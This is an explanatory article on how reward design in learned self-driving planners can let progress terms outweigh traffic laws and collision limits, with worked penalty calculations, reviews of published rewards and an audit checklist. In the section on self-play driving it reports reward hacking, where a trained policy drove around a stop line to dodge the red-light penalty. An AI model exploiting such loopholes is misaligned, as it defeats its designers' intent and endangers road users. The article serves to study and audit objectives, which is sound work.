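# When progress objectives override hard constraints in learned driving planners

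## How a driving planner works and what counts as a hard constraint

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving car that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Suppose an empty robotaxi comes up behind a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children climb aboard. The next lane is clear, and the robotaxi could be past in three seconds. But Texas law requires a driver to stop for such a bus and remain stopped, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), so the robotaxi stops and waits. Its developers trained the planner to collect points for covering ground, and it collects none while it waits.

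Training fits a planner to the objective as written, which may omit something its developers took for granted, such as that children's safety matters more than the points the planner earns. Waymo, the robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. A badly written objective can make a car do this, but so can several other components.

### The parts of a driving stack

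*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task within a specific set of operating conditions. Engineers call its chain of components the stack.

Perception first turns raw sensor signals into a description of the road, which might include a bus, a cyclist and a red light ahead. In the system described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned network fuses data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar, while a slower vision-language model handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Prediction then forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Both parts are usually learned. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion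 Planning*, judge that many AI products for perception and prediction are commercially mature, but that planning has not caught up.

The planner takes this description and decides what to do. Hu and colleagues divide the work into choosing a route from start to destination, a behaviour (follow, change lanes, yield) and a trajectory, meaning exact positions and times. Ordinary shortest-path search handles the route. The other two jobs may be learned, hand-written or both, with a shift towards learning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its hand-written code with an end-to-end network, which turns camera images into driving decisions, after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult". It also reports that Waymo has moved much further towards learned systems than its reputation suggests. Aurora,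 which builds self-driving trucks, combines the two approaches. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how its planner proposes many possible trajectories, ranks them and follows the best, repeating this many times a second. The ranking is mostly learned, with some hand-written rules.

Perception and planning are separate enough that a researcher can replace one and keep the other. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) froze the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end research model, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route on the same perception, so Look attributes those 31 crashes to the planner. The cause of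 the other 151 is less clear, since any of them may have involved a missed car, a bad forecast or a collision that no planner could have avoided. When a car drives past a school bus, we can likewise ask whether another planner would have stayed put given the same perception.

Before the car acts on a plan, a runtime check, which engineers often call a shield, can inspect the plan and reject it. According to Hu and colleagues, conventional, hand-written methods commonly do this job underneath a learned planner because an engineer can predict what they will do. The check can also be AI-based. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of this kind that compares every proposed trajectory with "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Waymo gives no figures there for how often the layer intervenes.

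When the main planner fails or the check rejects its plan, a simpler fallback behaviour takes over, usually to bring the car to a stop. The term in European law for this stable, stopped state is "minimal risk condition". The car has to reach it in the safest place that traffic and the road allow, and should not brake harder than 4 m/s² on the way unless something has failed badly.

The last participant is a human who provides remote assistance, which is information or advice given to a driverless car from a distance. This differs from remote control, since the European regulation forbids its remote operator to drive. The car sends a question, the person answers, and the car continues driving itself. When the car is behind the bus, the question might be whether the bus's signals are active. A mistaken "no" could let the car proceed even if the planner's objective were faultless.

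### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A learned planner is a policy, meaning a function that takes what the car perceives and assigns a probability to each action the car could take next. Developers have two main ways of producing one.

In imitation learning, developers train the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The method needs comparatively little data and produces driving that other people on the road can understand, but it also reproduces bad habits. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, argues that because many human drivers roll through stop signs, a pure imitator will too, and its developers end up patching the output with special-purpose code. Urmson is making the case for Aurora's own mixed design, but *RAD-LAD* (2026), which has no such commercial interest, similarly reports that planners trained purely by imitation often keep poorly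 to safety constraints when they drive in a simulator. Imitation is also weak on rare events. Few expert drivers have ever met wrong-way traffic on an interstate, so there is little to copy, and Bagnell gives this as a reason to write the rule by hand.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, unlike in a replay of recorded traffic. Waymo long relied heavily on human driving data and now also trains its driver through reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties.

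Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, publish a complete reward of this kind, simple enough to read term by term. At each time step the car earns

$$R = r_{\text{progress}} - p_{\text{heading}} - p_{\text{lateral}}$$

where the first term is the distance covered along the route since the last step, and the other two grow as the car points away from the route or drifts from the centre of its lane. Arrival adds 10. An episode that ends in some other way, for instance because time runs out, subtracts 5.

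A car waiting behind a school bus, straight and centred in its lane, receives exactly zero points per step. Waiting also reduces the present value of later points, because reinforcement learning multiplies a point received *t* steps from now by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a twenty-second wait shrinks the present value of everything the car receives afterwards to about 13 percent of what it would have been without the wait.

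The progress objective consists of the terms that reward moving along the route, saving time or not holding up traffic. Here, those are the distance term, the arrival bonus and the deduction for running out of time. A planner trained by imitation has no explicit progress term, but it can learn a preference for progress from the drivers it imitates, who were mostly trying to get somewhere. Aurora's method makes this preference nearly explicit by learning a reward function under which the recorded human driving is the most probable choice.

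Developers can discourage a bad outcome with a penalty or a cost. A penalty is a finite amount that they subtract from the reward, like the 5 points above. A cost, as safety researchers use the term, is a separate count that training tries to keep under a limit while it maximises the reward. (Papers on optimal control use "cost" for the whole quantity they minimise, including delay and discomfort.) Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 for a crash and 2 for leaving the road. Neither their reward nor their cost refers to traffic law, so a policy that drove past the school bus without touching anyone would incur no cost and would still earn its usual reward for the metres it drove. This omission is no fault in an experiment about crashes, but it is common. Learned planners "do not explicitly encode traffic regulations in the training objective", according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026),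 a benchmark for obedience to traffic signs.

### Hard constraints and preferences

A hard constraint is a requirement that the planner may not violate for any gain in progress or comfort. It must be met in every situation, not just on average over many drives. A preference is anything the planner may trade off. For example, the planner may accept a slightly later arrival for a gentler turn, or leave the middle of the lane to give a cyclist more room. If saving enough time would change the planner's decision to follow a rule, that rule is a preference, even if its designers call it a hard constraint.

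The difference shows in the mathematics of trajectory planning, which Hu and colleagues write (here in shortened notation, and without its limits on state and control values) as

$$\min_{u}\ J(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\ \text{ and }\ x_t \in \Omega_{\text{free}}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

The planner looks for the sequence of controls *u* (steering and acceleration at each time step *t*) that minimizes *J*, the sum over all steps of quantities such as discomfort and delay. The function *f* describes how the car moves, and Ω<sub>free</sub> is the set of states *x* in which the car hits nothing. Preferences belong in *J*, where a gain in one can offset a loss in another. A hard constraint belongs after "subject to", which rules out any path that leaves Ω<sub>free</sub>, however much time it would save. If an engineer moves the constraint into *J* as a penalty,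 the planner can violate it whenever doing so lowers the other terms by more than the penalty. For example, if each metre of progress lowers *J* by one point, two metres of progress offset a penalty of 2.

Even a rule in the right place constrains the planner only when the car recognises that the rule applies. Bagnell notes that Aurora can write "don't depart the roadway" into its planner only because the system has a meaningful internal representation of a roadway. Likewise, a rule to stop for school buses has no effect if perception misidentifies the bus as a parked truck.

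Regulators and developers treat three kinds of requirements as hard. One is physical safety. Under the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", as quoted in the law firm Sidley's analysis *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets no numerical thresholds, so developers must translate this requirement into distances, speeds and braking limits.

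Traffic law also sets hard constraints. European law requires an ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in, and the UN regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate compliance, as UN News (2026) reported. Some of these rules are precise enough to write directly into a planner. Urmson calls stopping at red lights an "invariant", which Aurora encodes instead of hoping the system will learn it. Law and physical safety usually require the same behavior, but not always. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is near harms nobody but still breaks the law. The Texas law also requires the car to remain stopped, so the duty does not weaken as the wait gets longer.

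The third kind, which engineers call the operational design domain, limits where and when the system may drive at all. According to Sidley, the UN draft requires a manufacturer to describe the geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic the system can deal with. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars are incapable, by design, of driving themselves outside the declared domain. The department may also impose its own limits on location, speed or weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car cleared only for dry streets has to stop when snow begins, even if its destination is one block away and the road looks drivable.

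Hard constraints can conflict. The planner must then break one to satisfy the other, but it may not break either to make progress. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, and the European regulation gives the highest priority to human life.

### Why the objective has to pay for progress

The objective still needs to include progress. A car that never leaves the depot is useless, but it hits nobody, runs no red lights and stays within its domain, so a policy trained on safety alone would have no reason to prefer any other behaviour. Milder forms of this problem occur in practice. Hu and colleagues warn that excessive yielding can reduce mobility, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe how failure penalties and explicit safety constraints often lead to policies so conservative that they perform the driving task poorly.

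Look's experiment used HUGSIM's score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping clear of imminent crashes and riding comfortably. Four of the sixteen textbook planners fixed the path and searched only for a speed profile along it. They collided less often per step driven than UniAD's learned planner, but they barely accelerated from their starting speed of one metre per second and completed little of the route. They averaged 29.4 against the learned planner's 32.0, though a score for safety alone would have ranked them higher.

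Standing still is not always safe either, because drivers approaching a car stopped in a moving lane must notice it in time to brake or steer around it. This is why European law calls for the safest possible place to stop rather than just the nearest, and why California requires manufacturers to report when a driverless car becomes immobilised. The European regulation also makes progress something of a duty, since an ADS must adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, though only "in an appropriate safety oriented way".

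That duty does not excuse driving past the bus. A British proposal of April 2026 clarifies the matching clause in the draft UN rules, which forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns are normal interaction and do not violate the clause, even though other road users have to adjust their speed. The same reasoning covers waiting for children to board. The reward that Keswani and Bhattacharyya use does not distinguish this kind of waiting from unreasonable disruption. A car earns zero for twenty seconds behind a school bus, and also for twenty seconds stopped for no reason at a green light.

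## Checking whether the training objective favours breaking a rule

### A finite penalty is a price

To stop a car from idling at green lights, a developer might subtract 0.1 points for every second it stands still. The same developer might subtract 5 points each time the car illegally passes a stopped school bus. Each number looks reasonable alone, but together they set a price for the illegal pass. A wait of *T* seconds costs 0.1*T* points and passing costs 5, so passing gives the higher total whenever

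$$0.1\,T > 5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad T > 50\ \text{seconds}$$

Suppose that every bus in the training simulator drives off within 30 seconds. The penalty for waiting never exceeds 3 points, while the penalty for passing is 5, so training produces a policy that stops for every bus, and tests in the same simulator show no violations. Then a real bus takes 90 seconds to load a child in a wheelchair. The penalty for waiting reaches 9 points, so the objective now favours passing. The policy may still wait, since nobody can be sure how it generalises beyond its training, but further training on long waits would teach it to pass.

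The break-even wait is shorter when the car is unsure whether the rule applies. If the car estimates a 40 percent chance that the bus has its stop arm out, the expected penalty for passing is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and passing scores better than waiting once the wait exceeds 20 seconds. With a 30-second wait ahead, the objective favours passing whenever the car's confidence that the arm is out is below 60 percent. This effect never appears in a simulator that gives the policy a perfect description of the bus.

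Discounting can lower the break-even point much further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, an endless wait subtracts only 1 point in present value, so the waiting charge alone would never justify passing. But waiting also delays any later rewards. If an arrival bonus of 10 lies just beyond the bus, a car that waits *n* steps loses (10 + 1)(1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>) points, which exceeds 5 after about six seconds.

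Some published rewards set fixed penalties for breaking rules. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, has a corrective reward that subtracts 2 points for running a red light, 2 for ignoring a stop sign and 5 for a collision, which makes one collision equivalent to two and a half red-light violations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward from Wang and colleagues (2020) in which a drive ends with −10 for a red-light violation and −50 for running out of time. A car that is about to run out of time at a red light therefore loses 40 fewer points by driving through it.

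Some developers multiply instead of subtracting. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, gives a flat −5 for a 3.2-second stretch of driving. Otherwise the car earns its progress multiplied by factors for such things as direction, speed and comfort. No factor can fall below 0.1, so bad driving shrinks the payment for a metre of progress but never makes it negative. Unless the car also incurs one of the separate deductions for near misses, driving badly still pays better than standing still. (PDMS, the main score of the NAVSIM driving benchmark, multiplies progress by safety factors too.)

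### How policies respond to the price

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to directly varying how much reward a car loses by breaking a rule. The policies were trained by self-play, in which many simulated cars driven by the same policy share the road, on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Each car was assigned its own random penalty coefficients, between 0 and 1, for hitting another vehicle, leaving the road and crossing a red light. The policy received these coefficients as input. The reward for reaching a waypoint was always 0.25, so a car with a red-light penalty of 0.2 could cross on red and make up the penalty at the next waypoint.

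Pairs in which both cars had a low collision penalty (a coefficient below 0.1) made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of collisions. Cars with a low off-road penalty left the road more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. The authors suspect that hitting the road edge brings so little benefit that a modest penalty already outweighs it. A finite penalty can therefore work well where the car gains almost nothing by breaking the rule. Waiting behind a school bus is a harder case, because the gain from passing grows with the wait.

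Even a high penalty fails if it applies to the wrong event. Sisask and colleagues tested their policies with every coefficient at its maximum in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84 percent came from a mismatch between CARLA and the training simulator over when a car counts as having entered the junction. In the other 16 percent, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line. The training simulator penalised only crossing that line while the light was red, and the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. Knox and colleagues object that the term implies the learner is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed objective, and they speak of loopholes instead. Training does not always produce such behaviour, however. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system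 whose reward Sisask and colleagues believe was very similar, ran very few red lights.

The Tartu reward contained no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy in 63 constructed encounters between two cars, the car that yielded changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid other cars, which often looks like obeying a stop sign, but there is no evidence that it used the signs.

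One remedy is to remove what the car gains by breaking the rule. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a simulated car immediately after it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, so a car that runs the light gets no benefit from being on the far side. The car loses all the reward it could still have earned, which is a lot early in a drive but very little near the end.

### The indifference-point test

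The bus example compares two certain outcomes. Driving usually involves a gamble, and Knox and colleagues devised a test for how large a gamble a reward will accept. It compares the total reward *G* of three trips. In the first the car stays parked, in the second it reaches its destination, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank success above staying parked, and staying parked above the crash. If the reward ranks them the same way, there is some probability of success *p* at which setting off and staying parked are worth the same:

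$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

At this indifference point the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. For a route of *L* kilometres, this gives

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

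A reward from Isele and colleagues (2018) for crossing an intersection subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for arriving. Staying parked until the 20-second limit totals −1, a four-second crossing totals 0.8, and a crash halfway totals −10.1. Attempting the crossing therefore scores the same on average as staying parked when the probability of crossing safely is *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. With a route of about 20 metres, this indifference point is 0.11 km per collision, so a car that crashed every 200 metres would score better than one that never moved.

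Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for driving and then crashing with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. One of these was for a racing game, which they say should not be held to road-safety standards. Another was the reward published with CARLA in 2017. They report that it gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 for a collision causing total damage, so a car that drove 500 metres and crashed earned about 501 points, against zero for staying parked.

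Only two rewards ranked the three trips correctly, with indifference points of 0.11 and 1.02 km per collision. The paper compares these with a rough estimate of the distance per collision for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the stricter reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers. The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no plausible change in those assumptions would close so large a gap.

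One argument for such low penalties is that an untrained planner crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this failure in two comparison methods whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but reply that developers can start from a better policy or gradually raise the collision penalty to its proper value. The low penalty is then temporary, and the final objective still reflects the risk people would accept.

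The authors also found that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the outcome itself. Developers do this because outcomes such as safe arrival come too late to guide learning well. But the rewarded behaviour can conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One highway reward gave half a point for each vehicle overtaken, which could encourage dangerous overtaking on a street with school buses. Of the papers studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true objective.

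All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy drove acceptably. A team working this way would accept the 5-point bus penalty as long as every test bus left within 30 seconds.

### What later audits found

The papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely date from 2017 to 2020, but two later reviews suggest that the design habits behind those results persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most rewards simply added their terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress. No paper they reviewed strictly enforced speed limits. Developers subtracted points according to how far the car exceeded the limit, so the car could still score higher by speeding if the progress it gained outweighed the penalty.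 The only method they found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks, which they considered impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that used CARLA. Its table of reward terms cites 72 papers for collision penalties but only seven for penalties on infractions such as running red lights. Some of the others studied tasks like lane keeping, where traffic lights may not arise, so the omission was not necessarily an oversight in every case. Still, the rewards in most of these papers would give a policy no direct incentive to obey traffic law.

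The same review lists eleven papers in which a training drive ends when the car stands still for too long, often after 30 to 60 seconds. This removes stuck cars from the simulator, but it also keeps long lawful waits out of training. One reward the review examined, from Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), avoids part of the problem by exempting cars that are behind an obstacle or at a red light. This exemption would not cover a car facing a school bus that has stopped on the other side of the road.

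Neither review calculates indifference points, but the test is easy to apply to a newer reward. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terminal rewards, and scoring a parked car at zero, the indifference point for vehicle collisions is an arrival probability of *p* = 10/35, or about 0.29. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the car crashes on seven trips out of ten. For pedestrians and cyclists, *p* rises only to 0.375. This calculation covers only the reward, and a separate safety cost during training could make the resulting policy far more careful.

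### Why raising the penalty is not enough

If a 5-point penalty is too small, a developer could try 50 or 5 million, but even moderate increases cause trouble. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one approach to penalising violations made the car stop too early. When the developers lowered the thresholds, the car could bypass the penalty and learned to break the rules.

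Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small mathematical example in which no penalty is right. Let *x* lie between 0 and π/2, and read it as how assertively a car drives. Delay is cos *x*, which falls as *x* rises, and risk is sin *x*, which grows. With a limit of 0.5 on risk, the best choice is *x* = π/6, which uses all the permitted risk and no more. Now replace the limit with a penalty coefficient *c* and minimise

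$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at *x* = π/2, where risk is highest. For any *c* above 1, it is at *x* = 0, where there is no risk and the delay is longest. When *c* equals 1, both endpoints are minima. No coefficient puts the minimum at π/6, because the curve is concave and a weighted sum of this kind has its minimum at one end.

A fixed penalty can give the right answer when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the developer knows the correct coefficient, but training a neural network rarely meets either condition. Ramirez and colleagues prefer methods that set an explicit limit, such as Lagrange multipliers, which adjust the coefficient during training. They also argue that explicit limits make developers more accountable. If a team raises the permitted violation rate from zero to 1 percent, everyone can see that it has relaxed the rule, whereas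 lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

Very large penalties run into a statistical problem, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out for rare accidents. Let *R* be the total reward of one drive. It equals −*r* if the drive ends in an accident, which happens with probability *p*, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. (Here *p* is the chance of an accident, not of success.) Accidents lower the expected reward by *pr*. If *pr* is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can gain more from completed overtakes than it loses in accidents. To keep accidents below probability *p*, the developer therefore needs

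$$r \gg \frac1p$$

For one accident in a billion drives, the penalty must be far greater than a billion. But the size of the penalty also determines how noisy training is. A common method, the policy gradient, estimates which way to change the policy's parameters θ from sampled drives, using

$$\hat\nabla = R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The sum points towards making the actions *a* that the car took in situations *s* more likely, and *R* sets how strongly to move that way, or the opposite way if it is negative. Any noise in *R* therefore enters the estimate directly. Because *R*² averages at least *pr*², and the mean of *R* is at most *pr* + (1 − *p*) in size, the variance satisfies

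$$\operatorname{Var}(R)\ \ge\ pr^2-\bigl(pr+(1-p)\bigr)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

For example, with *p* = 10<sup>−9</sup> and *r* = 10<sup>10</sup>, the variance is about 10<sup>11</sup> and the standard deviation about 316,000 points, while accident-free drives differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 points would take about 10<sup>13</sup> drives. Until the first accident, which takes a billion drives on average, the estimate includes no penalty for recklessness, and after it that single drive dominates the estimate.

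A standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the typical reward, from *R*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which the developer has to do from the same noisy drives. They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the planner.

The argument depends on accidents being as rare in training as on the road. Developers can stage dangerous situations more often, but only the ones they have thought of. The argument also applies less to school buses, because a developer can easily simulate thousands of stopped buses. For that rule, the size of the penalty is the greater concern.

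### What human demonstrations teach

Training by imitation avoids the need to choose a penalty, but it copies human violations such as the rolling stops that Urmson describes. The usual method adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, whether or not they obeyed the rule. If 30 percent of drivers in some situation roll through the stop sign, the policy that fits them best also rolls through 30 percent of the time.

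Learning a reward from demonstrations, as Aurora does, carries a similar risk. If drivers regularly roll through a stop sign to save two seconds, the reward that best explains their behaviour penalises the violation less than two seconds of delay. Knox and colleagues warn against trusting learned rewards blindly and suggest that their tests could partly check them.

Rare situations have little influence because the method averages its error over all recorded moments. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that the policy gives the correct action there a probability of 0.1 when it should be 0.99. This adds

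$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.1}\approx 0.00023$$

to the average error. The policy can cancel that by making ordinary recorded actions about 0.02 percent more probable, for instance by following other cars slightly more as humans do. A developer who watches only the average error would see no difference between a policy that obeys the bus rule and one that usually breaks it. Giving bus scenes more weight helps, provided that the recorded drivers stopped.

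Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that small copying errors also accumulate. A car that stops slightly too far forward at the bus may end up in a position no recorded driver was in, so it has no example of what to do next. *TrafficSignBench* notes that rule violations also become harder to detect and correct when conditions differ from training.

### A checklist for auditing an objective

An auditor can do most of the following with a calculator, before anyone trains a policy.

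1. Write down every reward term, the discount factor, the length of a time step and everything that ends a drive. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely had published all of this.
2. For each rule, work out how many seconds of waiting cost as much as breaking it. Compare the answer with the longest lawful wait on real roads, including whatever the car would earn afterwards.
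3. Repeat the calculation with the car only 40 percent sure that the rule applies.
4. Calculate the total reward for staying parked, arriving and crashing halfway, and from these the kilometres per collision. Then compare a lawful wait with an illegal pass that harms nobody.
5. Check whether ending a drive by breaking a rule is cheaper than running out of time, and whether long lawful stops end the drive.
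6. Look for ways to break the rule without triggering the penalty, such as driving around a stop line.
7. If the policy learns from human driving, count how often each rule applied in the recordings and how often the drivers obeyed it.
8. After training, halve the penalty and train again. If violations rise, the policy is treating the rule as a preference.
9. Record every reduction in a penalty as a change to a safety requirement, with a reason and the name of whoever approved it.

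## Training for progress and measuring what happens to safety

### The trade inside PDMS

A calculator can show what an objective favours, but it takes a training run to show what a policy learns from it. Many recent runs use NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving, because its score can serve as the reward during training and as the mark afterwards. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the planner receives sensor data from one moment and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulator drives the car along this path while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. The path then earns a score between 0 and 1, the PDMS:

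$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- *NC* (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- *DAC* (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1.
- *EP* (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene could cover without crashing or leaving the road. It cannot exceed 1.
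- *TTC* (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction, and otherwise 1.
- *C* (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

Papers report the averages over all scenes as percentages.

Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, no amount of progress can rescue a scene in which the car hits a pedestrian. Over many scenes, though, progress can make up for crashes. Suppose that a planner drives a share *s* of the scenes safely, with perfect time-to-collision and comfort marks, and scores zero in the rest. Its average is

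$$s \times \frac{5\,EP + 7}{12}$$

With an EP of 0.8 and 98 percent of scenes safe, the score is 0.98 × 11/12, or about 0.898. If EP rises to 1, the fraction 11/12 becomes 1, and the planner gets the same score with only 89.8 percent of scenes safe. It then crashes or leaves the road in about one scene in ten instead of one in fifty.

A planner that is unsure how a scene will turn out faces the same trade-off. A cautious path with an EP of 0.8 and a 2 percent risk of crashing has an expected score of 0.898, while a bold path with an EP of 1 and a 10 percent risk has 0.9. The bold path scores higher because the penalty for a crash is finite, so enough extra progress can outweigh a higher risk of crashing.

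The human drivers in the recordings average 94.8, with an EP of 87.5 and nearly perfect scores on everything else. A planner with an EP of 100 could match that average while failing in about one scene in twenty.

In NAVSIM's second version, a gain in progress offsets a somewhat smaller loss of safety. The formula given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multipliers. It also adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average, which reduces the weight of progress from 5/12 to 5/16. The same rise in EP would then make up for a fall in safe scenes from 98 to 91.9 percent.

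### A controlled comparison of progress-led and safety-led training

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards by training the same starting model with each. That model was AutoDrive-P3, a planner built on a vision-language model, after it had learned to imitate human drivers but before any reinforcement learning. For each scene, the planner generates eight trajectories and the simulator scores them. The training method, GRPO, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

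The progress-led reward was PDMS itself. The safety-led reward was zero if the car left the road or caused a collision with another road user. Otherwise, it was the sum of the NC and DAC scores and a bonus for ending near where the human driver did. It had no separate term for progress.

| Training after imitation | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 81.7 | 87.8 |
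| Progress-led only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety-led only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Strict safety, gradually relaxed | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress-led, then safety-led | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Progress-led training raised EP by seven points, but collisions and road departures also increased. The policy left the drivable area in 4.9 percent of scenes, compared with 2.3 percent after safety-led training, and failed the time-to-collision test in 15.2 percent, compared with 2.7 percent. Its NC score was 5.2 points below perfect, compared with 0.9 points after safety-led training. These gaps are not exact crash rates, because a collision with a static object still earns half marks.

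PDMS also fell, from 87.8 to 85.7, even though it was the reward. The formula's trade-off between progress and safety cannot explain the drop, because the policy lost more points through crashes than it gained through progress. Ye and colleagues suggest that progress is the easiest part of PDMS to improve, so the policy first learns to drive further forward and only later starts to become safer, when it is already searching among aggressive trajectories. If so, training can pass through an unsafe policy even when every calculation shows that the objective weighs safety properly, and a developer who stops training at that stage will put the unsafe policy in the car.

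They accepted the unsafe phase and followed it with safety-led training. After three passes through the data with PDMS as the reward and two with the safety-led reward, the model kept its progress and recovered most of its safety. Its final PDMS of 91.8 beat the 90.2 from AutoDrive-P3's original recipe, which began with strict safety constraints and relaxed them over ten passes.

But NC, DAC and TTC all ended slightly lower than under the original recipe, by 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 points. On NAVSIM's test set of about 12,000 scenes, the car leaves the road in roughly 50 more scenes and comes too close to a collision in roughly 130 more. PDMS rose because progress rose by 5.2 points. Under the same schedule, another planner, ReCogDrive, also gained 0.4 points of PDMS, but it scored better on all three safety measures and slightly worse on progress. PDMS can therefore rise whether safety improves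 or worsens.

The score also influenced which version the researchers preferred. When they added TTC to the safety-led reward, all three safety metrics improved slightly, but EP fell from 88.9 to 86.9 and PDMS from 91.8 to 91.2. They described this version as over-conservative and left TTC out. The trade-off between safety and progress in PDMS can therefore affect a planner through model selection, even when the reward in the last stage of training does not include it.

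*S2Planner* (2026) warns that such tables cannot be checked by putting the averages into the PDMS formula. For the final AutoDrive-P3, this gives 89.7 instead of 91.8, because the simulator computes PDMS scene by scene, and a scene that already scores zero for a collision loses nothing more for a poor TTC score.

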